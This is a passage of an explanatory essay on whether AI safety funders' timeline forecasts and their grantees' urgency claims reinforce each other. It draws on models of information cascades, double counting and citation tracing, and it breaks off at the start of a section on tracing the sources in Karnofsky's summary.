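# Feedback between AI safety funders' timelines and their grantees' claims of urgency

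## What the suspected loop is and who is in it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A few foundations pay for most of the work done outside AI companies and governments. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The work's urgency depends a good deal on when powerful AI will arrive, and some of these foundations have also written or paid for well-known forecasts of its arrival. Several people in and around the field suspect that the foundations' grantmaking and forecasting reinforce each other.

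In 2020 Open Philanthropy shared a report by Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, which gave 2050 as the median date for AI that would transform the world economy. In the suspected loop, a research group that wants a grant cites the report to argue that its work cannot wait. A grant officer reads the application along with a dozen like it, concludes that well-informed people are worried, and becomes surer of the original estimate. The next forecast reflects that extra confidence, and the next applicants cite it. This could happen without anyone lying, but the extra confidence would not come from new evidence about AI.

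### Four claims

The suspicion contains four claims, and the evidence for one can be good while the evidence for another is poor:

1. Funders write timeline forecasts or pay others to write them.
2. Grantees, the people and organisations that receive the money, rely on those forecasts when they say their work is urgent.
3. Funders treat their grantees' urgency as evidence about when AI will arrive.
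4. As a result, people in the field are more confident about the date than the evidence warrants.

Whether funders produce forecasts is the easiest thing to check, because reports are signed and grants are recorded. Cotra's report, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need, is a funder-produced forecast because an employee of the funder wrote it. A funder-paid forecast is one that outsiders make with the funder's money. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and forecasts on AI progress, receives such funding. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the foundation was renewing its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four.

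Reliance is harder to establish, because agreement alone does not show it. A grantee may have deferred to the funder, adopting its estimate on trust without judging the reasons, but both may also have looked at the same data, or the funder may have picked people who already agreed. Selection is plausible here. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers describe reshaping proposals as they investigate them and headhunting founders for organisations they think ought to exist. If a funder recruits a founder to fill a gap that is pressing only if AI is near, the founder will probably believe that AI is near. A field that formed this way would show widespread agreement even if no grantee had ever cited a funder's report, and that agreement would still be weak evidence for the funder's view.

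Funders' own accounts are the best evidence of whether they listen to grantees' urgency. Oehlsen's first reason for speeding up was that "many experts have updated" towards earlier dates. She did not say which experts, or who pays them. But she also gave reasons that do not depend on any grantee's opinion, such as revenue growth at AI companies and her own daily use of AI. A funder could listen to its grantees and still speed up mostly for other reasons.

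The claim about excess confidence does not follow from the other three. A grant officer who knows that an applicant took its date from the foundation's own report can give that date little weight, and the loop does little harm. The harm comes from double counting, which means treating opinions that rest on the same evidence as if each were new evidence. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions and ignore what they know themselves.

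### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A full timeline gives a probability for each year, but people in conversation mostly quote the median, the year by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level.

A median can hide wide disagreement. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). In 2017 Ord had staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, draw their probability curves for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their median is 2034, but they span 55 years. The participants did not see one another's curves, which gave some protection against copying.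 But Ord asked for their current beliefs, which may already have taken colleagues' views into account. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from the reasons alone, setting aside what others believe.

A timeline is also hard to interpret without knowing which event it forecasts. Transformative AI is, loosely, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. During that revolution, annual growth in world output rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.1% before 1700 to 1% after 1850. By analogy, Cotra defined transformative AI more precisely as software that would raise growth tenfold again, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 20% a year, the world economy doubles in about four years.

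This is a very demanding standard. Matthew Barnett, who quoted the definition in the same discussion, wrote in December 2025 that his own median date for meeting it was around 2045 and that he did not think events had refuted Cotra's forecast. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might agree with Barnett about nearly everything technical and disagree only about how fast new software changes an economy. The definition can also change when people repeat a forecast. An appeal that quotes Cotra's 2050 as the date for AGI changes what she was forecasting and probably makes her forecast sound later than she meant. A grantee that quotes an AGI date as the date for explosive growth makes the opposite mistake.

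### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. Published totals for its AI giving in the same year differ by a factor of more than two because they count different things. Oehlsen's figures cover technical safety research, security and field-building (training programmes and other ways of bringing people in). In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger gave a figure for the technical safety team alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that also makes grants, adds up the public records of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly.

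| What the figure covers | Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety team only | Coefficient Giving | $46M | $157M | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | over $1B |
| AI fund plus catastrophic-risk fund | Manifund | – | $409M | $1B |
| All causes, including global health and farm animals | Coefficient Giving | – | over $1B | – |

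Of the two "over $1B" entries, one is everything the foundation gave in 2025, including for malaria vaccines, and the other is what it expects to commit to AI safety work in 2026. Its AI funding is growing steeply. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to this AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. The public records lag, and as of November 2026 they did not include the foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

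The other funders are much smaller. For 2025, Manifund puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million. For 2026, it expects $200 million from Longview, $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation figure is for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, biological and cyber defence, and the effects of AI on young people. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

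If we add up Manifund's rows, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the money in 2025 and about 54% of the money expected in 2026. These shares are rough because many entries are best guesses and some dollars appear in two rows. But they suggest that the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, even as the foundation's giving more than doubles.

The funders are also less separate than their names suggest. For years the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed the money of one donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its main 2026 round, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million. He is also among the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. An applicant who wins support from all three has persuaded three sets of evaluators, which is some evidence in the applicant's favor, but much of the money comes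 from the same household.

Many appeals for funding go to a small number of funders, and the largest of these has published views on AI timelines. These conditions make the loop possible, but they don't show that it operates.

### How the suspicion took shape

The earliest version of the suspected loop concerned trust rather than timelines. In 2017, Ben Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* argued that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had built "closed validation loops". (Effective altruism is the movement, closely tied to both, that tries to do the most good with given resources.) GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and by the money donors moved on its advice, both of which are measures of trust. That trust then justified a wider remit, with more speculative grants that were harder to check, and eventually a $30 million grant to OpenAI that came with a board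 seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Hoffman compared this to a child who covers her own behaviour chart in stickers. He complained that nobody had gone back to see whether the promised benefits had arrived.

Open Philanthropy was aware of part of the problem. Hoffman quoted its own warning that a charity which gets most of its money from one funder may become "accountable primarily to us". Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also found a passage in which Karnofsky wrote that his main technical advisers on AI were close friends, that they were not a representative sample of researchers, and that relying on them too heavily carried risks. Being aware of these biases does not mean Open Philanthropy corrected for them. Timelines do have one advantage over the charitable track record that Hoffman criticised, because the predicted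 dates eventually arrive and the forecasts can be checked.

Jessica Taylor applied the suspicion to forecasts in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that people have an incentive to predict that AI is near, because doing so attracts more money than predicting that it is far off. She was especially wary of an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, so outsiders could not check them. The organisation said that publishing them would bring AGI closer.

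Critics of the essay replied that researchers had incentives to give long timelines too. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, had good reason to sound cautious, and in 2019 a distant date was the respectable one. The critics said one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. That seems right. Taylor had identified a real pressure, but finding out which way the field leaned on balance would require measuring the opposing pressure too, and neither side had done so. Six years later, one participant who had shared some of Taylor's doubts returned to the thread to say that the boosters, whatever their motives, had been right that people were underrating AI.

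Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) leaves motive aside. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves, and that everyone was updating on everyone else's views "as if they were independent impressions" when they all came from perhaps ten people, a number given only as an example. Clarke expected this to cause overconfidence, and expected small groups whose members talk mostly to each other to converge on a date. Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to, for example "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". Ajeya Cotra worked at the field's largest funder, so an applicant who wrote that in a grant application to it would have been repeating its own employee's timelines back to it.

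Evan Gaensbauer described a small example of this in a comment under Clarke's post. He recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He traced the claim back a step or two to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later, but counting his opinion a dozen times overstated the evidence for it.

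The most recent version of the suspicion runs in the opposite direction. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had sought money from Open Philanthropy, complained that the funder's timelines had been too long. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organization's view, and that MIRI should address such premises if it wanted funding. This is direct testimony that a funder's forecast put pressure on what an applicant would say, but it is one man's memory, and others disputed his broader account. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. One LessWrong commenter replied that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years.

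Whoever is right about that history, the loop would strengthen whatever date the funder already believed. In 2020, applicants who echoed the published forecast would have shifted towards 2050, while in 2026 they would shift towards the next few years. Evidence that applicants are echoing funders today would be a reason to hold short timelines less firmly, but it would not by itself show that the true date is later.

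## How repeated opinions come to look like independent evidence

How much repetition should weaken anyone's confidence in a shared opinion depends on how people came to agree. In 1992, two economics papers showed that sensible people who watch one another can all settle on the wrong answer, even when most of their own evidence points to the right one.

### Cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a line of people who each choose between two options. Each person has one private piece of evidence, a "signal", and can see the choices of everyone earlier in the line but not their signals.

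Suppose people are asked in turn whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Both answers start out equally likely, and each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. The first person follows her signal, so the second can infer it from her answer. If his own signal agrees, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and we assume he follows his own.

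Suppose the first two people said yes and the third person's signal says no. Each signal shifts the odds by a factor of two, so two signals for yes and one against leave the odds at 2 to 1 for yes, and she says yes. She would also have said yes if her signal had agreed, so the fourth person learns nothing new from her answer. He and everyone after him face the same choice she did, and they all say yes whatever their own evidence, a pattern called an information cascade.

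The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree, their answers cancel, and the next two people start afresh. The first pair to agree is therefore wrong one time in five, and because everyone after them copies their answer, a crowd of a million is no more reliable than that pair. Copying helps a little, since one person alone would be wrong one time in three. But if people had announced their signals instead, the majority would be right 88% of the time among 11 people and more than 99.9% among 101.

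Banerjee gave an example with two restaurants in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Of 100 people, 99 then get a signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so he falls back on the 51% and picks A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice and does the same, and all 100 eat at A.

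The one-in-five figure assumes that people follow their own signal when their evidence is evenly balanced, as in Banerjee's formal model. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin instead, which hides some signals from later people and raises the error rate to two in seven, or 29%.

A leader with slightly better evidence can make the group worse off. If the first person's signal is right a little more than two times in three, the second person should defer to her even when his own signal disagrees, and so should everyone else. The crowd is then right about 67% of the time instead of 80%. A large funder that employs its own forecasters and publishes early is in a similar position to that first person. Some courts guard against this by having junior judges vote first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice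 back to the ancient Sanhedrin. A funder could similarly ask applicants for their timelines before publishing its own.

### Why strict cascades fit timelines poorly

People give timelines as numbers and usually attach some reasons to them, while people in the cascade model see only one another's yes-or-no choices.

Numerical forecasts preserve information that yes-or-no answers lose. Someone whose own evidence points to 2050, and who hears colleagues say 2035, can settle on 2039, and the next person can infer from the extra four years that she had evidence of her own. Cascades don't form if every change in a person's evidence changes what that person does. Banerjee's model produces herds even with a continuous range of options, but it gives no payoff for a near miss. For most purposes, a forecast that misses by a year is almost as good as an exact one.

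Rounding removes some of this protection, and people who talk only about "short" and "long" timelines have just two options. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues includes a calculation of how far crowds end up from the truth when people choose among evenly spaced options between 0 and 1. With signals that were right 70% of the time, going from three options to five cut the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. With signals that were right only 51% of the time, even 49 options did no better than three.

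Reasons help because readers can check them. One reply Clarke suggested people might give was that they had thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030. Such a person has used the funder's framework without adopting its date. But checking takes time, and according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, wrong cascades still sometimes occur if learning the reasons behind a predecessor's choice takes even a little effort. In the basic model, if gathering one's own evidence takes a little effort, everyone after the first person copies her. This second case seems closer to how most people get their timelines, since they can quote one in seconds, whereas working one out can take weeks.

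Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, pointed out that people may think they are weighing technical arguments when they are really deferring to whoever made them. They may also hear only one side, because people who expect AI soon may not mention the counterarguments.

The cascade model fits grants better than forecasts because a funder either makes a grant or doesn't, and can often see which other funders have. Letting funders choose how much to give may not prevent herding. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can survive when investors can invest any amount, provided they also choose when to invest.

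Even if a cascade formed around an AI date, it would have trouble lasting. People in a cascade know that the agreement rests on little evidence, so one public signal as strong as a single person's own can make them use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much this helps when signals are right 75% of the time. After 1,000 people, the chance of being in the right cascade was 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one, and 98% with an average of ten. AI companies release new models and test results far more often than that. Forecasters disagree about what these releases imply, which makes them less useful than the public signals in the model, but a strict cascade around the wrong date should still have broken several times by now.

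### Double counting

People can double-count opinions even when they don't act one after another or face a yes-or-no choice. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, which the paper calls persuasion bias. In the model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. A foundation that talks to most of the field could therefore sway it more than the foundation's accuracy justifies.

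Suppose a grant officer gives transformative AI by 2040 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She reads a report whose evidence is three times as likely to turn up if AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Multiplying her odds by this likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 4, or 43%. Then an applicant who has read the same report tells her that AI is probably coming by 2040. If she counts this as new evidence of equal strength, her odds triple again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. If she does the same with a second applicant who echoes the report, her odds reach 27 to 4, or 87%. All the evidence still comes from the one report, so she should still be at 43%.

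Few applicants merely repeat the report. If the first applicant also had his own evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the officer should move from 43% to 53%. If she treats his whole view as independent of the report, she ends up at 77%. Ignoring him entirely would leave her at 43%, which is also a mistake, but a smaller one in this case.

The same arithmetic applies to late dates. Evidence against 2040 with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 would lower the officer's probability from 20% to 8%, and counting one repetition of it as new evidence would lower it to below 3%.

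Double counting compounds when people report one after another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model by Eyster and Rabin in which each person assumes that everyone earlier relied on private evidence alone. The second person counts the first person's evidence once, the third counts it twice, the fourth four times and the tenth 256 times. People in this model can report their exact degrees of belief, so giving numerical probabilities does not prevent the double counting. The earliest opinions dominate, and the group becomes highly confident even when it is wrong.

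In a cascade, people are never very sure, so a little new evidence can change their minds. Double counting makes people more confident as more of them agree, so an old mistake is harder to correct than a new one.

Funders can also overcorrect for copying. The same review covers a model by Bohren in which some people see earlier choices and others do not. If people estimate the amount of copying roughly correctly, they eventually reach the truth. People who badly underestimate it can become certain of the wrong answer, while those who badly overestimate it keep changing their minds. A funder that dismissed every applicant's view as copied would be overestimating it.

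Experiments suggest that double counting is common but far from universal. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites a study in which Enke and Zimmermann found it widespread even in simple tasks where the sources overlapped mechanically. In a field experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, people who dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours also failed to allow for repeated information. But in laboratory games by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, many participants responded sensibly to what earlier players had done, and only some neglected the overlap. Grant officers may do better than experimental participants because they can ask an applicant where a date came from.

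### How many opinions a crowd is worth

If n equally good forecasters have errors that all correlate with one another at r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived this formula for experts who state probabilities. Twenty voices with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 20/16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more voices barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r.

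| Correlation between errors | 5 voices | 20 voices | 100 voices | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident experts start from even odds and give an event probabilities of 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is 88%, higher than either forecast. If their errors correlate at 0.95, the best estimate is 76%, roughly halfway between the two forecasts. Kahn also simulated ten experts and scored different ways of combining their forecasts. When the experts' errors were correlated, treating them as independent made the scores steeply worse as the number of experts grew.

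In the formula, r measures the correlation between forecasters' errors, not how closely their forecasts agree. Twenty forecasters who all give nearly the right date for separate good reasons will agree closely, and each is still worth listening to. So we can't infer r from the similar dates that AI safety grantees give. Estimating it directly would take many resolved forecasts by the same people, and most timelines haven't reached their dates. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. Asking people whom they follow, as Clarke did in a survey, or tracing who cites whose forecast can show how much the sources overlap, but neither gives a value for r.

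The shape of the network matters too. In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2024) studied experts who share forecasts before reporting to a decision-maker who does not know they have talked. Each expert reports the average of their own forecast and those they have seen. Among sparse networks that connect everyone, the worst is a star, in which one expert talks to all the others and the others do not talk to each other.

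Suppose a hub and 19 other forecasters start with estimates whose errors are independent. Each of the 19 reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the hub's, and the hub reports the average of all 20 original estimates. If a decision-maker then averages the 20 reports, the hub's original estimate gets 48% of the weight instead of 5%, and the result is only as precise as about four independent forecasts. In Fernandes's model, this makes the average noisier without pushing it towards earlier or later dates, and the decision-maker has no way of noticing.

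A dominant funder resembles the hub of a star network, and it also reads the reports and makes the decisions. Grantees talk to each other, though, so the real network is less centralized than a star.

### Agreement without copying

If a funder picks people who already share its view, the opinions it hears can be heavily skewed. Suppose half of all qualified researchers expect transformative AI soon, and these researchers are four times as likely as the rest to apply for AI safety money and get it. Then 80% of grantees will expect transformative AI soon. Even if each reached that view independently, a funder that treats its grantees as a sample of expert opinion will be badly wrong about what experts think. *A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000) describes this mistake, in which people behave as if those they listen to were a representative sample of the well-informed.

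Emrik's comment gives a comparison from philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, about 70% of those who specialise in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, against 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to take up the subject. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from selection, and the same problem affects AI safety researchers.

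People also agree because they have seen the same events. If a new model does in an hour what used to take a programmer a week, funders and grantees will probably both shorten their timelines, and so will people with no connection to either. This is the most innocent explanation for agreement, but if twenty people revise their forecasts after the same release, their revisions are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. Their agreement is still some evidence of how to interpret the release, at least if they did not consult one another first.

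Grantees might also say what funders want to hear. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people gain by convincing whoever pays them that they are right. An applicant in that position may repeat the funder's timeline without believing it.

These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is important |
| --- | --- |
| Strict cascade | Views reverse suddenly after modest public news |
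| Double counting | Confidence grows as more people repeat a view, without new evidence, and forecasts turn out overconfident |
| Selection | Funded people give earlier dates than equally expert unfunded people, and already did so before their first grant |
| Common response to events | Outsiders with no ties to the funder move at the same time and in the same direction |
| Pleasing the funder | Grantees give different dates in applications and in anonymous surveys |

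None of these signs is conclusive. A gap between funded and unfunded people might appear because grantees adopt the funder's views after they are funded, which is why their views before the first grant matter. Forecasters are often overconfident for reasons unrelated to repeated opinions. Outsiders who change their timelines at the same time as the funder may have been reading its reports. Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, a funder might select people who expect AI soon, and those people might then all react to the same new model.

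### Testing whether an outside source is independent

Surveys, prediction platforms and markets can help tell these explanations apart only if they are independent enough of the funder. We can check each one for three kinds of connection to the funder.

**Shared money** means that the source gets funding from the funder, or from an organisation that the funder supports.

**Shared people** means that the same individuals, or their close colleagues, produce both forecasts. An anonymous survey can have this problem if many of the respondents are grantees. So can a panel with no funding from the foundation, if its members used to work there.

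**Shared evidence** means that both forecasts rest on the same data, model or report. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who share evidence. If two analysts each examine ten data points and have eight in common, they have examined only 12 between them, so someone who counts 20 will be too confident.

Shared evidence is the most direct cause of error, because people double count it. It is also the hardest to avoid, since everyone who forecasts AI looks at many of the same models and benchmarks. A source that used the same public data but a different method would still be a partial check, because it could expose a mistake in the funder's method. A source that started from the funder's own forecast would be a much weaker check.

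Shared money does not by itself make a source wrong. Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power companies use can be accurate whoever pays for them, and other researchers can redo the calculations. If a foundation pays for a survey of thousands of researchers it has never funded, their answers may be far more independent of it than the opinion of an unpaid blogger who took the date 2050 from Cotra's report. Shared money is a problem to the extent that it makes the source's errors resemble the funder's. That can happen if the funder chooses who gets asked, if it stops supporting forecasters who disagree with it, or if forecasters fear that it might. When a source shares the funder's money, it therefore helps to know who picked the respondents, who could have blocked publication, and whether the source has ever published a date the funder would not have liked.

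## Which timeline forecasts funders paid for, and who cites them

By September 2021 Open Philanthropy's staff had released six analyses that bear on when transformative AI might arrive. The analyses covered the arrival date itself, the brain's computing power, the history and prospects of economic growth, and the record of past AI predictions. Only Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson gave probabilities that transformative AI would arrive by particular years. They used very different methods, and their probabilities differ a lot.

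### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when AI would reach roughly human level. She shared her report as a draft, and it was still a draft when she discussed it on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but the Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* joked that a long document likely to affect millions of dollars of funding was fairly formal.

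Cotra asked when someone would be able and willing to pay for enough computation to train a transformative model. The answer depends on how much computation the training would take, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how much developers would spend.

Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest starts from one human upbringing, which comes to 10²⁴ operations if a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult. The highest adds up the activity of all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans, around 10⁴¹ operations. Another starts from the amount of information in the human genome. The other three estimate the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a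 brain, and they differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

Cotra then assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the amount needed about as often. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and budgets to double every two years until they reached about 1% of a large economy's annual output. Together these trends multiply the effective computation a developer can buy by about 2.5 a year. A tenfold error in the computation needed therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years, or about four once budgets reach that limit. But the highest and lowest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude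 apart, so the date still depends heavily on the weight given to each, which Cotra chose by judgement.

Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by about 2050 (rounded from 2053 in her spreadsheet) and 80% by 2100. She also wrote that anything from 2% to 45% could be defensible for 2036, and that a plausible median might fall anywhere from 2040 to 2090. Citing the report for "2050" alone leaves out her range for the median.

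### Davidson's two reports

In a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, Davidson asked how likely someone should think people are to build AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a first answer. After n failed attempts, it puts the chance of success on the next one at 1/(n + 2). If we date the field from 1956 and count each year as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success is then 1 in 66 for 2021, and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

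Davidson thought this was too generous, because Laplace's rule implies that AI researchers had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. He preferred a starting chance of around 1 in 300, which changes the formula to 1/(n + 300) and lowers the figure for 2036 to about 4%. Counting researchers or computation instead of years raises it again, because both have grown so fast that each recent year counts as many attempts. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and about 20% by 2100.

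The simplest versions of Davidson's method, which count only years or researchers, need none of Cotra's inputs. The versions that count computation also need projections of spending and hardware prices, and some use biological anchors to set the starting chance, so they could share errors with her forecast. Davidson's estimate also deliberately leaves out evidence such as what current AI systems can do, so anyone who has that evidence should move away from its numbers. It is most useful for showing that an early date was not obviously absurd. Still, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's probability for 2100, which was a quarter of Cotra's. We would not expect that from a funder that wanted every forecast to make its grants look urgent.

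Davidson's 2023 report on "takeoff speeds" draws much more on Cotra's work. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Like Cotra, he began by estimating how much computation would be enough to train the more capable system. He then added a feedback effect, in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms, which brings full automation sooner. He put roughly even odds on takeoff lasting less than three years. If Cotra's way of estimating training requirements is badly wrong, the dates in Davidson's model are too, so someone who cites both reports is not citing two fully independent sources.

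### Forecasts that funders buy from others

Coefficient Giving also pays outsiders for forecasts and for the data behind them. One of them, Epoch AI, measures quantities that a forecaster like Cotra needs, such as how fast hardware and algorithms improve. The foundation has also funded forecasting platforms and surveys of AI researchers, so it has funded several of the sources that could serve as outside checks on its timelines.

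Epoch's staff have nonetheless disagreed with the foundation's about timelines. In 2023 Cotra, Ege Erdil of Epoch and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, wrote a dialogue on LessWrong called *AI Timelines*. They compared their median forecasts for when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil gave 2177 as his median for when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy as it did in 2023.

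Erdil was only one member of Epoch's staff, but he worked at a funded organisation and published a much later date than the funder's own forecaster. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used the compute-based approach of Cotra's draft and Davidson's takeoff report, yet their medians in the dialogue differed by a factor of three. Any error in that approach would affect both medians, but Kokotajlo had not simply taken his date from the foundation.

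### How to trace a claim to its source

Citation tracing can show how many independent sources support a claim. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) is the model for this method. Greenberg, a neurologist, traced the claim that a protein called beta amyloid builds up in and injures the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, recorded the 675 citations they made about it, and read each paper to see whether it contained data.

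Of the ten papers with data that bore directly on the claim, four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations from other papers to these ten. Most authors reached the data, if at all, through reviews. Four reviews with no data of their own, all by one research group, lay on 95% of all citation chains in the network. Greenberg simulated a literature in which every author who cited the supporting evidence also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. In that simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

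Some authors also presented hypotheses as facts. One paper stated that the protein appears before other signs of the disease, but cited an earlier paper in which this was only a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine were to papers that did not mention it.

Greenberg also checked whether these habits reached grant applications. He requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and the agency released nine. He found biased citation or invented support in eight of them, and some applicants used it to justify the work they proposed. Applicants for AI safety grants may do something similar. But because all nine proposals were funded, we can't tell whether citing this way improved anyone's chances.

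Citation tracing also works on numbers. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced citations through 3,693 documents for two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of global freshwater withdrawals. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that either stated the figure without data or a source, or did not contain it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures had original data. In 9% of the chains, someone had made a cautious statement firmer, for example by changing "approximately 70%" to "70%", and in about 8% someone had done the reverse.

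A poorly sourced claim can still be true. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from the available data, irrigation accounted for 45% to 90% of water withdrawals, so 70% may well be about right. The share of wheat and maize grown under irrigation was between 18% and 50%, which puts 40% towards the top of the range. Both figures had been repeated thousands of times, but they were much less certain than that suggested.

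An odd citation can reveal copying. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes an analysis of 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Only two papers cited the one small study that had compared patients with and without the operation. But 14 of the 51 cited a single case report in a 1944 lecture whose title doesn't hint at it. Treasure concluded that researchers must have passed the citation on to one another. The same test could work for timelines. If several grant applicants described Cotra's 2050 as her date for AGI, which it was not, they probably copied the error from one another or from a common summary.

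### Following the sources in Karnofsky's summary

The method needs a small change for forecasts, because nobody has data from the future. A chain of citations can end in a measurement, such as the price of chips, in someone's opinion, or in a model that combines the two. If it ends in a model, the model's inputs need tracing too.

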